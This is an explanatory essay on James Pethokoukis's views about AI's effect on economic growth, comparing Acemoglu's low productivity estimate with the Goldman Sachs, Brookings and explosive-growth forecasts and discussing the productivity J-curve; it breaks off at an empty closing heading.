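# James Pethokoukis on how much AI will raise economic growth: Acemoglu's low estimate and the optimists

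## Who Pethokoukis is and what the growth forecasts measure

James Pethokoukis is an American policy analyst who writes about economic growth and technology. He holds the DeWitt Wallace Chair at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, edits its AEIdeas blog, and writes *Faster, Please!*, a newsletter on Substack. Since 2022, much of his writing has been about how much artificial intelligence will raise American productivity and GDP. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects a total gain of under 1% over a decade. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs expect a gain many times larger, and a few researchers think AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. Pethokoukis has written about all of these views and hopes the high forecasts are right.

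### An Up Wing conservative

His book *The Conservative Futurist* came out in October 2023. In *Remaining Realistic and Optimistic About the Promise of the Future*, a podcast from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), he recalled that he began it during the pandemic as a drearier book about why nobody lives on Mars and why the average family does not earn $200,000 a year. Then SpaceX flew people into orbit, gene editing advanced, and AI began to produce results, so he wrote a fairly hopeful book instead. He thinks AI mattered most.

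In the book, Pethokoukis calls people on the left or the right "Up Wing" if they favour faster technological progress and economic growth and accept that jobs, firms and cities will change along the way. "Down Wing" people, whom he also finds in both parties, doubt that growth is worth the disruption. YesPress' *Faster, Please*, a profile of the newsletter, traces the labels to FM-2030, a futurist writer of the 1970s. Pethokoukis grew up in the Reagan years and told the ITIF hosts that he wants to conserve the inheritance of free markets and liberal democracy, not the social arrangements of the 1950s.

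Pethokoukis's politics give him a stake in the forecasts. The Up Wing programme would look practical if AI doubled productivity growth, but would lose its best current example if AI added almost nothing. That is a reason to distinguish his hopes from his predictions, though it isn't evidence against his views.

Pethokoukis's case for growth starts from the slowdown he describes in *(Un)Happy 50th Anniversary of the Great Stagnation! But There's Hope!* (2023). In the quarter century after the Second World War, US GDP grew by nearly 4% a year and output per hour by nearly 3%. Both slowed sharply in 1973 and, apart from a boom between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, have mostly stayed slow. He cites Jason Furman, Barack Obama's former chief economist, who calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace from 1973 to 2013, incomes in 2013 would have been 58% higher, or about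 $30,000 more for the median household. A difference of a little over one percentage point a year, which is too small to notice in any single year, adds up to 58% over those forty years.

Furman's $30,000 holds only if households share the gain in proportion to their incomes. Many critics think they no longer do. In *The productivity-pay 'gap'*, a February 2022 post in Faster, Please!, Pethokoukis disputed the popular notion that productivity has stopped driving pay and called the usual chart comparing the two misleading. This matters a lot to him because an AI boom that didn't raise wages would be a much weaker argument for his politics.

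He also treats the growth rate as something a country can partly choose. Pethokoukis describes his newsletter, Faster, Please!, as based on the idea that policy can speed up growth by supporting scientists, technologists and entrepreneurs. In an early post, *America's possible post-pandemic boom*, he looked at a modest productivity pickup forecast by Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics and wrote that he was confident the country could do better. A claim about what the United States could achieve with better policy is different from a forecast of what it will achieve, and Pethokoukis moves easily between the two.

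### Four terms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It is the figure reported in the news, and the one Pethokoukis usually means when he writes "productivity".

Total factor productivity (TFP) is narrower. Economists often trace output to the quantity of labour, the quantity of capital and TFP, as the authors of the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) do. TFP growth is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. A bakery that buys a second oven for the same staff may raise its output per hour without raising TFP. One that reorganises its shifts and bakes more bread with the same ovens and the same hours raises both. In growth rates:

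labour productivity growth = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)

Pethokoukis treats TFP as a stand-in for technological progress and better business practice, and puts it at nearly half of long-run productivity growth.

Potential growth is the rate at which an economy can grow without overheating. It is roughly the growth of hours worked plus the growth of output per hour, or labour productivity. If hours grow by 0.5% a year and productivity by 1.3%, potential growth is 1.8%. The Federal Reserve's long-run forecast was also 1.8% in August 2024, when Pethokoukis, in *Has America Accelerated?* (2024), compared it with a market strategist's estimate of about 4%.

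A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form in 1992. Whether generative AI qualifies affects how much one should expect from it, because a technology that people use to invent other things can be worth far more than the working hours it saves directly. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) found "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a tool for making inventions.

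### Why the forecasts are easy to confuse

In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise US labour productivity by about 1.5 percentage points a year over a decade, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*. The headline figure in Acemoglu's April 2024 paper is 0.66%. The two figures appear to differ by a factor of about two.

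Goldman's estimate of 1.5 points is an addition to growth every year, while Acemoglu's 0.66% is the total gain over ten years. An extra 1.5 points a year compounds to about 16% after a decade (1.015^10 ≈ 1.16), and Acemoglu's total is equivalent to about 0.066% a year. Goldman's estimate is more than twenty times Acemoglu's whether they are compared by year or by decade.

Only a small part of that gap comes from the choice of measure. Goldman's economists estimated labour productivity, while Acemoglu estimated TFP. When TFP rises, firms usually invest more, and the new capital raises output per hour further. In the textbook case, where capital earns a third of income and grows in step with output, a 0.66% rise in TFP raises labour productivity by about 1%. Goldman's estimate is still sixteen times as large as that.

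Writing for the website Project Syndicate, Acemoglu (2024) disputes another Goldman forecast, that generative AI will raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. That is about 0.68% a year, which is easy to confuse with Acemoglu's own estimate of 0.66% for the entire decade.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries, and asked how likely it was by 2100. The 30% figure is a threshold, and nobody offers it as a central estimate for the next ten years.

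| Forecast | Quantity | Place | Period | Size as stated | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | TFP | United States | Ten years | 0.66% in total | 0.66% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 (reported by Bloomberg) | Labour productivity | United States | Ten years | 1.5 points a year | About 16% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 (cited by Acemoglu) | GDP | World | Ten years | 7% in total | 7% |
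| Explosive growth (Davidson's threshold) | Gross world product | World | By 2100 | Over 30% a year | About fourteenfold, if it lasted |

The forecasters also assume different kinds of AI. Acemoglu and Goldman's economists ask what happens as firms adopt AI that does some of the tasks people now do. Explosive growth requires AI that can replace human workers nearly everywhere. The White House economists made the same distinction in 2026. They accepted that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, but left such AI out of most of their analysis. A reader can therefore agree with Acemoglu about the next decade and still think explosive growth is quite likely later in the century.

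US labour productivity grew by 1.3% a year in the decade through 2022, according to Bloomberg, so Goldman's extra 1.5 points would bring it to 2.8%, roughly the postwar pace whose loss Pethokoukis regrets. That baseline has since risen, as CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts growth since 2022 at 2.4% a year, with the cause unsettled. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, according to a chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Electric light, antibiotics and the computer all arrived in those years, and the average hardly moved. A great invention may therefore only keep growth at 2% when it would otherwise have slowed. Anyone who expects AI to raise the rate has to explain why its effect would differ from electricity's.

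### What he expected before April 2024

Pethokoukis had an explanation of that kind by late 2020. The week Google's DeepMind announced that its AI could predict how proteins fold, he wrote a column for The Week titled *Is the great stagnation over?* In it, he called himself "cautiously hopeful" that a new Roaring Twenties might follow the pandemic, but conceded that economists did not expect one. The Congressional Budget Office had just projected that potential growth would be almost a third slower than over the previous fifty years.

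His hope rested mainly on AI as a "super-researcher" rather than as a way to automate customer service. He cited work by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and John Van Reenen, who found that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years, or increase it by about 5.5% a year, to keep income per person growing at a constant rate, because new ideas are getting harder to find. AI could ease that burden if it could do some of the searching. Pethokoukis gave the example of an MIT model that could screen more than a hundred million chemical compounds in days and had found a new antibiotic. Examples like this show that AI can speed up a particular search, but not how much of research consists of such searches or how soon a discovery becomes a product that people buy.

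By 2022 he was calling the idea a thesis. AEI's *Productivity growth*, a dated list of its scholars' writing, includes his post "5 Reasons Why I Still Believe In My New Roaring '20s Thesis" under 18 April 2022. A month later, half a year before ChatGPT's release, he discussed the potential for such a decade on *Monkey Business* (2022), an episode of the podcast The Remnant.

In January 2023 Pethokoukis supported the research argument with estimates from a paper by Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson. They found that research using deep learning depends more heavily on capital, chiefly computing power, than other research does. More capital per scientist should make each scientist more productive. If deep learning changed the rest of American research as it had changed computer vision, they calculated, productivity growth would rise to between 2.1% and 2.4% a year, from an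 average of 1.2% since 1948. (That 1.2% must refer to total factor productivity, since labour productivity grew considerably faster over that period.) Pethokoukis called such an increase "pretty significant" and thought it would, by itself, let the economy grow as fast in future as it had in the past. But extending the computer vision result to other research is a large assumption, because computer vision had abundant data and quick, cheap tests of whether a new method worked, and much of science has neither.

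Pethokoukis brought generative AI into his argument that spring. In *What markets are telling us about ChatGPT as a general purpose technology*, posted on 9 May 2023, he called the early signs promising and pointed to studies of writers, coders and customer-service staff. He also described a paper by Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, who compared the share prices of firms whose workers were more and less exposed to generative AI. The more exposed firms' shares did better by about 0.4% a day around the release of ChatGPT. Investors plainly thought something important had happened, but the gap reflects which firms they expected to benefit and is weak evidence about the size of the economy. Pethokoukis wrote that research assistance was the most promising use of AI and also the hardest to forecast.

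On 10 May 2023, *Machines of mind* (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023) made the case for an AI-powered productivity boom. It was published by the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. Pethokoukis' post "The Case for an AI-Driven Productivity Boom" is dated 12 May, and in July he set out the Brookings figures in *What would be the impact of an AI boom on interest rates and inflation?* (2023). If generative AI makes knowledge workers 30% more productive over a decade or so, and they do 60% of the economy's work, total productivity rises by 18%. Over ten years that is about 1.7 percentage points a year, close to Goldman's estimate. The Brookings economists added that AI would also speed up innovation by making researchers more productive. If researchers became 20% more productive, productivity growth could rise permanently from 2% to 2.4% a year.

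Pethokoukis called the faster innovation the more significant effect, but it builds up slowly. An extra 0.4 points a year takes about 42 years to add up to 18%. The word "permanently" is also hard to reconcile with the research he had cited in 2020. If research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth steady, a one-off improvement of 20% in researchers' productivity is worth about three and a half years of that increase. Growth would stay higher only if AI kept making researchers more productive. That could happen, but the Brookings arithmetic does not establish it. Pethokoukis did warn his readers that it was early days for all such estimates. He described the general prospect as "hopefully AI to the rescue" after five quarters in which US productivity had been lower than a year before.

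Pethokoukis' most expansive post of the period, *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?* (25 September 2023), describes a paper by Ege Erdil and Besiroglu, researchers at the institute Epoch, who put explosive growth this century at "about as likely as not". Their main argument is that AI could remove a limit on the supply of labour. People can use the proceeds of growth to build more machines, but not more workers. If AI could do a worker's job, they could build AI workers too, and the extra output would pay for still more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that growth would pass 30% a year if an AI system could do one person's work for less than $15,000 a year and the economy invested at least a fifth of its output. They based the $15,000 on the price of computing and a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. They also argued that incomplete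 automation could produce a burst of explosive growth as output rose to a higher level, even if growth then slowed again.

Pethokoukis's summary ends with the judgement that explosive growth "appears a substantial possibility, not a remote one", but he was condensing Erdil and Besiroglu's case when he wrote it. The comments that are plainly his own, "Yeah!" and, in the subtitle, "I'll take it!", show that he welcomes the prospect but not how likely he thinks it is.

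In the same summary, Pethokoukis lists obstacles to explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks, slow adoption, misaligned AI, the difficulty of innovation and problems of measurement. He concludes that most of them seem surmountable individually, but this is a weak step because explosive growth requires overcoming all the real ones. If there were five independent obstacles, each with an 80% chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all five would be about one in three.

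## How Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs reach different numbers

Acemoglu circulated the working paper behind his low estimate in April 2024, seven months after Pethokoukis wrote about explosive growth. Goldman's economists responded within two months. Both sides estimate how many tasks AI will change and how much it will save on each, so putting Goldman's assumptions into Acemoglu's formula can show which ones account for the different results.

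### Acemoglu's multiplication

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), the published version of that paper, starts from a task-based model, which treats production as a set of tasks done by people or machines. An insurance office, for example, reads claims, checks them against policies, telephones customers and pays out. In the model, AI can raise output by taking over a task from a worker, helping a worker do a task faster, making machines better at tasks they already do, or creating new tasks. Acemoglu's headline estimate covers only the first two.

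To get from tasks to the whole economy, he uses a version of Hulten's theorem. Suppose that reading claims makes up 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper. The economy then saves 0.1% of its resources and can use them to produce about 0.1% more. Firms will also rearrange their work around the cheaper task, but if they were already operating efficiently, a small saving leaves them little to gain from that. So:

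TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The formula is reliable for small savings and less so for large ones. The true gain is larger than the formula's estimate if a much cheaper task lets firms expand into new business, and smaller if the other steps hold up production.

For the share of tasks, Acemoglu begins with a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, from which he calculates that 19.9% of tasks, weighted by value, are "exposed", meaning that AI could do them or speed them up considerably. He then assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate only 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. For the cost saving, he takes an average of 27% from two experiments. That is a saving on labour, which accounts for a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 14.4%. The whole estimate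 is one line:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

The first draft had a slightly higher ceiling of 0.71%. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the abstract with that figure in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

The 23% is the weakest of these inputs. It comes from a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered only computer vision. A vision system often needs cameras, as well as engineers to adapt it to one workplace, whereas an office worker can use a language model through a web browser. Language models therefore probably pay for themselves in a larger share of the tasks they can do. Thompson's team also based the 23% on costs at the time, but Acemoglu applies it to the next ten years, when costs are likely to fall. If all the exposed tasks were worth automating, his formula would give 2.9% (author's calculation).

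The cost savings matter less, and neither of two possible changes to them would bring Acemoglu's result anywhere near Goldman's. His average saving of 27% comes from two experiments, one by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on professional writing and one by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-service agents. He left out a third, in which programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot saved 56%, because they were writing simple routines of a kind common in the tool's training data. Including it would raise the average saving to 36% and his result from 0.66% to about 0.9%. The customer-service figure may also be low. The agents' productivity rose by almost 14% in the first month but settled about 25% higher after three months, according to an article on interest.co.nz. With the later figure, Acemoglu's total would be about 0.8% (author's calculation).

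Acemoglu then lowers his estimate to 0.53% (0.55% in the first draft) because he expects smaller savings on tasks that are hard for AI to learn. The experiments tested work with a fairly clear measure of success. Finding the cause of a patient's persistent cough depends much more on context, and there may be no objective record of good decisions for an AI to learn from. The estimate would fall by about the same amount if a quarter of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on them.

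According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Acemoglu and the more optimistic economist Anton Korinek disagree mainly about whether AI will learn to do complex work that depends on context. But removing Acemoglu's deduction for such work raises his estimate by only 0.13 points, to 0.66%. To get a large number, a reader would still have to believe that AI can do many more tasks or save much more on each.

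Added capital makes the gain in GDP larger than the gain in TFP. Dividing the TFP gain of 0.53% by labour's share of income, 57%, gives 0.93%, which matches Acemoglu's estimate of a GDP gain of about 0.9% over the decade.

His estimate includes nothing for new tasks or for discoveries that scientists make with AI, though he doesn't dismiss either. In an interview that Goldman published in June 2024, he said generative AI could fundamentally change research and development, perhaps over 20 to 30 years, but that few if any of these changes would come within ten. The zero for science is therefore an assumption based on his own judgement about timing. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to leaving out new tasks and improvements in machines that already do a job. The objection describes the calculation fairly, and it means that 0.66% is a poor guide to everything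 AI might do, but it doesn't show how large the missing gains are.

### Goldman's 15%, 9%, 7% and 6%

*Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg 2024), an issue of Goldman's research series, published the Acemoglu interview alongside a reply by Joseph Briggs, a senior global economist at the bank. Briggs assumes that generative AI will eventually automate 25% of all work tasks. In his scenario, most workers keep their jobs and produce more, while some lose their jobs and find others, many in occupations the technology has made possible. Firms add enough capital to equip this more productive workforce. Once adoption is widespread, he estimates, US labour productivity and GDP are both about 15% higher than they would have been without generative AI.

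Goldman's 2023 estimate of 1.5 points a year spreads this 15% over a ten-year adoption period. If adoption takes 20 years, the annual gain falls to 0.7 points, and if it takes 30, to 0.5. Goldman's scenarios range from 0.3 points a year if AI is much less powerful than in the baseline to 2.9 if it is much more powerful. Newspapers usually quote only the middle of this range.

Goldman's estimate also depends heavily on what happens to people who lose their jobs. The annual gain is 1.3 percentage points in the scenario with no displacement and 2.4 in the one with more displacement than the baseline. Growth rises with displacement because Goldman's economists assume that displaced workers find new jobs and add to output there. If many stayed unemployed or retired early, displacement would add much less to growth.

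Goldman's estimate for the world is lower, at 7% of GDP, partly because poorer countries have less office work. Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimate in Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* that AI could automate around 25% of work in advanced economies and 10–20% in emerging ones.

The June 2024 report adds two more American figures, a rise of about 9% in productivity and one of 6.1% in GDP, and describes both as gains over the next decade. They are inconsistent if both cover a decade, because more capital should make the gain in GDP larger than the gain in TFP. In a footnote, Briggs gets 9.2% by multiplying the 15% by labour's share of output, 62%. The 9.2% is therefore the TFP part of the gain at full adoption, however long that takes.

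The 6.1% is Goldman's actual forecast for 2034, when it expects adoption to still be incomplete. When the bank's economists added AI to their long-run forecasts in autumn 2023, they added only 0.4 points to annual US growth by 2034. That figure is net, because they assumed that some investment in AI would replace other investment and that productivity would have grown more slowly without AI. Leaving out those two offsets, Briggs estimates that AI will make GDP 6.1% higher in 2034. He expects most of the gain to come late in the period. AEI's *Is the AI revolution losing steam or just heating up* quotes a Goldman forecast that the boost to US productivity growth won't exceed 0.1 points until 2027.

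The fairest comparison for the decade is therefore Goldman's 6.1% of GDP against Acemoglu's 0.9%. This roughly sevenfold gap is still a serious disagreement, but it is less than half the sixteenfold gap between the figures for full adoption and Acemoglu's.

### Goldman's tasks in Acemoglu's formula

With Goldman's figure for the share of tasks and Acemoglu's figures for everything else, the formula gives 25% × 14.4%, or 3.6%. The author calculated the first four rows of the table from the two sides' inputs, and the last two rows are Goldman's estimates.

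| Assumptions | Sum | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's, before the deduction for hard tasks | 4.6% × 14.4% | 0.66% TFP |
| All exposed tasks automated | 19.9% × 14.4% | 2.9% TFP |
| Goldman's share of tasks | 25% × 14.4% | 3.6% TFP |
| Goldman's share of tasks, and savings from all three experiments | 25% × 19.2% | 4.8% TFP |
| Goldman's full estimate | Adds reallocation, new tasks and higher output per worker | 9.2% TFP |
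| The same, with added capital | 9.2% ÷ 62% | About 15% GDP |

Goldman's higher share of tasks explains about a third of the gap in TFP, and its larger cost savings explain another seventh. Closing the remaining half or so, 4.4 of 8.5 points, requires assuming that displaced workers will move to productive new jobs and that AI will create new tasks and products, which Acemoglu leaves out. Goldman then adds almost 6 points of GDP for capital, but the two barely disagree on this step, since Acemoglu makes a similar adjustment to his much smaller number.

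Briggs's own breakdown gives more weight to the number of tasks. Starting from Acemoglu's 0.53%, he attributes 4.6 points of the difference to the share of tasks automated, 2.4 to reallocation and new tasks, and 1.7 to cost savings and the higher output of workers who keep their jobs. The breakdowns differ partly because the inputs multiply one another. Automating more tasks adds little if AI saves 14% on each and far more if it saves 30%, so the contribution of the extra tasks depends on which assumption one changes first. Briggs calculated it in both orders and took the average. By either method, the cost savings that Acemoglu drew from the experiments explain only a small part of the difference.

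Using Goldman's share of tasks but none of its other assumptions gives a TFP gain of 3.6%, equivalent to a GDP gain of nearly 6% after firms have added capital. That GDP gain is close to Goldman's forecast for 2034. Spread over ten years, it is a bit more than half a percentage point of growth a year, which would be valuable but well short of the postwar boom that Pethokoukis would like to see again.

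### The argument over cost and new work

Goldman first responded on 5 June 2024. *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* (2024) reported that the bank kept its 15% estimate and attributed the difference from Acemoglu's figure to the scope of automation and the reallocation of labour. Briggs concedes more in his article in the 25 June issue. He writes that he and his colleagues are very sympathetic to Acemoglu's point that automating many exposed tasks isn't cost-effective today, and that it "may not become so even within the next ten years". By his own breakdown, 4.3 points of the gap depend on those tasks, so he has given up much of the case for a large gain by 2034, though he still defends a large gain eventually.

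For the longer run, he argues that new technologies usually get cheaper quickly and that an AI application costs little to use once built. Fully automating the exposed tasks could save several thousand dollars per worker per year, so firms have a strong reason to keep trying. Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, disagreed with him in the same issue. He expected the industry to spend about a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure and doubted that costs would ever fall enough to make automating a large share of tasks affordable. He thought the difficulty of making the chips might keep competitors out. But Covello was mostly asking whether investors would earn a return, which is separate from whether the economy gains, since a price war among AI companies could ruin their shareholders while making automation cheap for everybody else.

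Acemoglu accepted that AI would improve and become cheaper, but he doubted that more data and more chips would bring the improvement quickly. A model trained on twice as much Reddit data, for example, may be no better at helping a customer with a faulty video service. This doesn't refute Briggs's argument about cost, because a fall in price would make more tasks worth automating even if the models never improved. Acemoglu's stronger point is that small firms may be slow to adopt AI whatever it costs.

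Briggs cites research on new work by David Autor, an MIT colleague of Acemoglu's, and co-authors. They found that 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and Briggs calculates from their estimates that new occupations account for more than 85% of employment growth since then. Acemoglu replied that this pattern is "not a law of nature" and depends on which technologies people choose to develop. He hopes that AI will create new tasks but will not assume it.

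Autor's evidence suggests that zero is too low for the long run. It is less helpful for the next ten years because it covers eighty years, and ordinary growth over that period already includes the benefits of new occupations. AI would have to create valuable work faster than earlier technologies did to lift growth above its usual rate. Briggs's 2.4 points for reallocation and new tasks may be right, but the history he cites can't establish such a precise number.

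Acemoglu said the two forecasts differ mainly in timing, and Briggs more or less agreed, writing that the gains might come later than people commonly appreciate. In August, Acemoglu (2024) acknowledged in *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist* that both the 4.6% and AI's effect on science were hugely uncertain. His estimate has changed little since, and was about 0.55% in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

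Other economists have used Acemoglu's formula and reached much larger results. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the research into it and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, according to the article on interest.co.nz. That is about ten times Acemoglu's annual figure, and it doesn't assume a revolution in science. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points, so economists who accept Hulten's theorem and the task-based model can still expect anything from a negligible gain to a large one.

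### Pethokoukis and the dispute

Pethokoukis wrote about the dispute three times in 2024. AEI lists two pieces in Faster, Please!, "Are We Overestimating AI's Potential Economic Oomph?" (29 May) and "AI's Economic Potential: Goldman Sachs Responds to Daron Acemoglu" (5 June), and one on AEIdeas, "There's Nothing Simple About the Macroeconomics of AI" (28 October).

Pethokoukis wrote in 2020 that he hoped AI would matter most as a "super-researcher". Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate isn't evidence against this, because he left scientific discovery out of the calculation. But his judgement that discoveries will take more than a decade to affect the economy is a real objection, since even the antibiotic Pethokoukis cited would normally need years of trials before it could add anything to GDP.

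The second is the Brookings estimate of 18%, which uses Acemoglu's method with different inputs. Its 30% gain for knowledge workers is close to the 27% Acemoglu took from the experiments, so nearly all of the difference comes from the share of work counted, which is 60% for Brookings and 4.6% for Acemoglu. The Brookings economists applied the gain to everything knowledge workers do, including meetings, negotiations and site visits, while Acemoglu counted only tasks that AI could help with and that firms could profitably automate by 2034. The 60% is surely too high for a ten-year forecast, and the 4.6% rests on a study of computer vision.

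## Why weak early data did not change his mind

Neither Acemoglu nor Goldman's economists expected AI to add much to American productivity in its first few years. Pethokoukis regards a slow start as normal for a general-purpose technology. He often explains it with the productivity J-curve, an idea from a 2021 paper of that name by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Daniel Rock of the Wharton School and Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago. He has interviewed two of them on his podcast.

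### The J-curve in one firm

A firm that buys an AI system usually has to retrain its staff and reorganise its work before the system is much use. Syverson (2026) treats this effort as investment, because the firm pays now to produce more later. Statisticians would count an office building as output if the firm's employees built one, but they usually don't count redesigned procedures. They still count the hours employees spend on the redesign, so the firm looks less productive than it is.

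The error later reverses. The new procedures help people produce more, as a machine would, but the accounts don't list them as capital, so statisticians attribute to TFP some output that comes from an asset the firm built earlier.

Suppose an insurance office has 100 employees, who cost $10 million a year and whose claims processing is worth $10 million. In the first year, ten of them stop processing claims and redesign the work around AI, which costs $1 million in wages. In the second year, all 100 process claims, and their work is worth $11.5 million. Suppose also that a year's use of the new procedures is worth $0.3 million, which might be the yearly rent on a $1 million machine, and that the firm has no other costs.

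| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the statistics | $10m | $9m | $11.5m |
| Inputs in the statistics | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Measured TFP (before = 100) | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Output including the new procedures | $10m | $10m | $11.5m |
| Inputs including use of the procedures | $10m | $10m | $10.3m |
| TFP with everything counted | 100 | 100 | 112 |

Measured TFP falls by 10% in the first year and rises by 28% in the second. With everything counted, TFP stays level in the first year and then rises by 12%.

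Some firms are always retraining people, so statisticians always miss some investment. The omission lowers measured growth only while the missed investment grows faster than the rest of output.

The effect was large but slow for computers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US TFP at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if it counted the intangible investment that went with computer hardware and software. Spread over forty years, that gap adds less than 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Syverson adds that the period of understated growth can last well beyond a decade. The reasoning that justifies adjusting weak early figures upward also requires adjusting the strong later ones downward.

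People also use "J-curve" for a simpler claim, that firms benefit late because they take years to reorganise. In that case the figures may be right and the gains don't exist yet, whereas if statisticians are missing investment, the country already produces more than the figures show.

### His answers to the sceptics

In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims argued that the AI revolution was already losing steam because models were improving more slowly, AI companies were spending more on chips than they earned, and few workers relied on the tools. Pethokoukis replied on AEI's blog that it was probably too early to say. He took slow adoption seriously, citing Goldman's finding that fewer than 5% of firms used generative AI. But he also cited the bank's survey of chief information officers, in which only 12% planned to spend at least 5% of their IT budgets on generative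 AI in the next year, while half expected to do so within three years.

He also quoted Goldman's forecast that AI would give the US a negligible boost before 2027 and that most of the global gain would come after 2030. Goldman's economists predicted the delay before seeing weak data, which gives them a better case than someone who thinks of it afterward. But someone who expects nothing from AI would also have predicted almost no boost before 2027, so being right about the first years is little evidence that Goldman is right about the years after 2030.

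Mims's claim about slowing progress has held up poorly, though his point about adoption has held up better. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, by February 2026 the latest models could complete tasks lasting hours with little supervision, but their effect on output was much less impressive.

In *The Age of AI*, Pethokoukis (2025) replied to the doubters again that March, writing that economists will "likely be the last folks" to declare an age of AI. The gains from electrification and computers, he argued, appeared in the statistics long after people could see the effects elsewhere. He approved of economists' insistence on evidence. But if they are always late, the fact that they have not yet declared an age of AI is weak evidence either way.

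Earlier technologies did take a long time to raise productivity. Factory owners took decades to redesign their plants around electric motors. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came in the mid-1990s. Pethokoukis also admires Alan Greenspan's judgement as chairman of the Federal Reserve. In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #38*, he recalls that Greenspan resisted raising interest rates in September 1996 because he correctly believed productivity was accelerating, although the official data did not clearly show it.

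But these technologies all succeeded. People rarely tell stories about inventions that looked weak in the statistics and stayed that way, and it may be hard to tell the two kinds apart in the early years. Someone who had made Greenspan's bet when Solow made his joke would have been wrong for most of a decade.

Pethokoukis made the argument most strongly on 12 May 2025. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had tracked 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and early 2024 and found that chatbots had virtually no effect on pay, hours or employment. *Productivity paradox* (Pethokoukis, 2025) said that AI's negligible economic impact so far "should encourage rather than alarm technology optimists", because economists would expect the same at first from a technology that will eventually reshape the economy.

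A technology that never transforms the economy would probably also show no effect this early. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is transformative, and that a transformative technology has an 80% chance of showing no effect this early, compared with 95% for a minor one. After seeing no effect, the reader should lower the 50% to about 46%. So Pethokoukis is right that the Danish result is a poor reason for alarm, but it isn't a reason for encouragement either. How readily the Danes took up the tools is a better one. The strict J-curve doesn't explain the result, because it concerns output that statisticians miss, and Humlum and Vestergaard measured pay, hours and jobs.

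Three days later, in *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't*, published in Faster, Please!, he wrote about the Mayo Clinic, which employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make them obsolete within five years. Mayo's radiologists use more than 250 algorithms, but the minutes saved have little effect on a $28 trillion economy. Pethokoukis expects a large national gain only when thousands of organisations do the same.

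He then used the J-curve to reconcile the Danish study with two American ones. Economists at the St. Louis Fed found that industries using AI more had seen faster productivity growth. Economists at JPMorgan compared industries on three measures of AI use and found no clear relationship. Pethokoukis placed the Danish workers and the industries in the JPMorgan study in the trough of the curve, and the leading industries in the St. Louis Fed study on the way up.

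That explanation is too convenient, because both American teams compared US industries since the pandemic and so were looking at much the same firms at much the same point on any curve. Different measures of AI use probably explain more of the disagreement, and Pethokoukis explicitly set those aside. He did relay the less comfortable possibility that AI's promise may be overstated, at least in the short run.

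In February 2026 he used the J-curve argument against people who expected too much too soon. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer had compared the state of AI to the first weeks of Covid. In *AI anxiety*, published in Faster, Please!, Pethokoukis answered that fewer than one in five US business establishments had adopted AI, and that large, regulated institutions would first have to spend heavily on data, compliance and retraining. He added other limits on growth that might last longer. He would have had no reason to use the J-curve against a fellow optimist if he had wanted it only as an excuse for weak data.

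Rock was Pethokoukis's guest that April in *The future of work in an age of AI*, published by Faster, Please! According to YesPress, Rock's optimistic case was productivity growth of 2–4% a year. That range is wide, since US productivity already grew slightly more than 2% in 2025, while 4% would comfortably exceed the growth of the 1990s boom.

In June, in Faster, Please!'s *AI, jobs, and productivity*, Brynjolfsson called the returns from AI so far "somewhat disappointing". He said this was natural, because firms need new processes and skills, and the returns from steam and electricity took decades. His argument is mostly that firms reorganise slowly, which gives Pethokoukis a reason to be patient but not to think the economy is already much more productive than it looks.

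### Productivity since 2022

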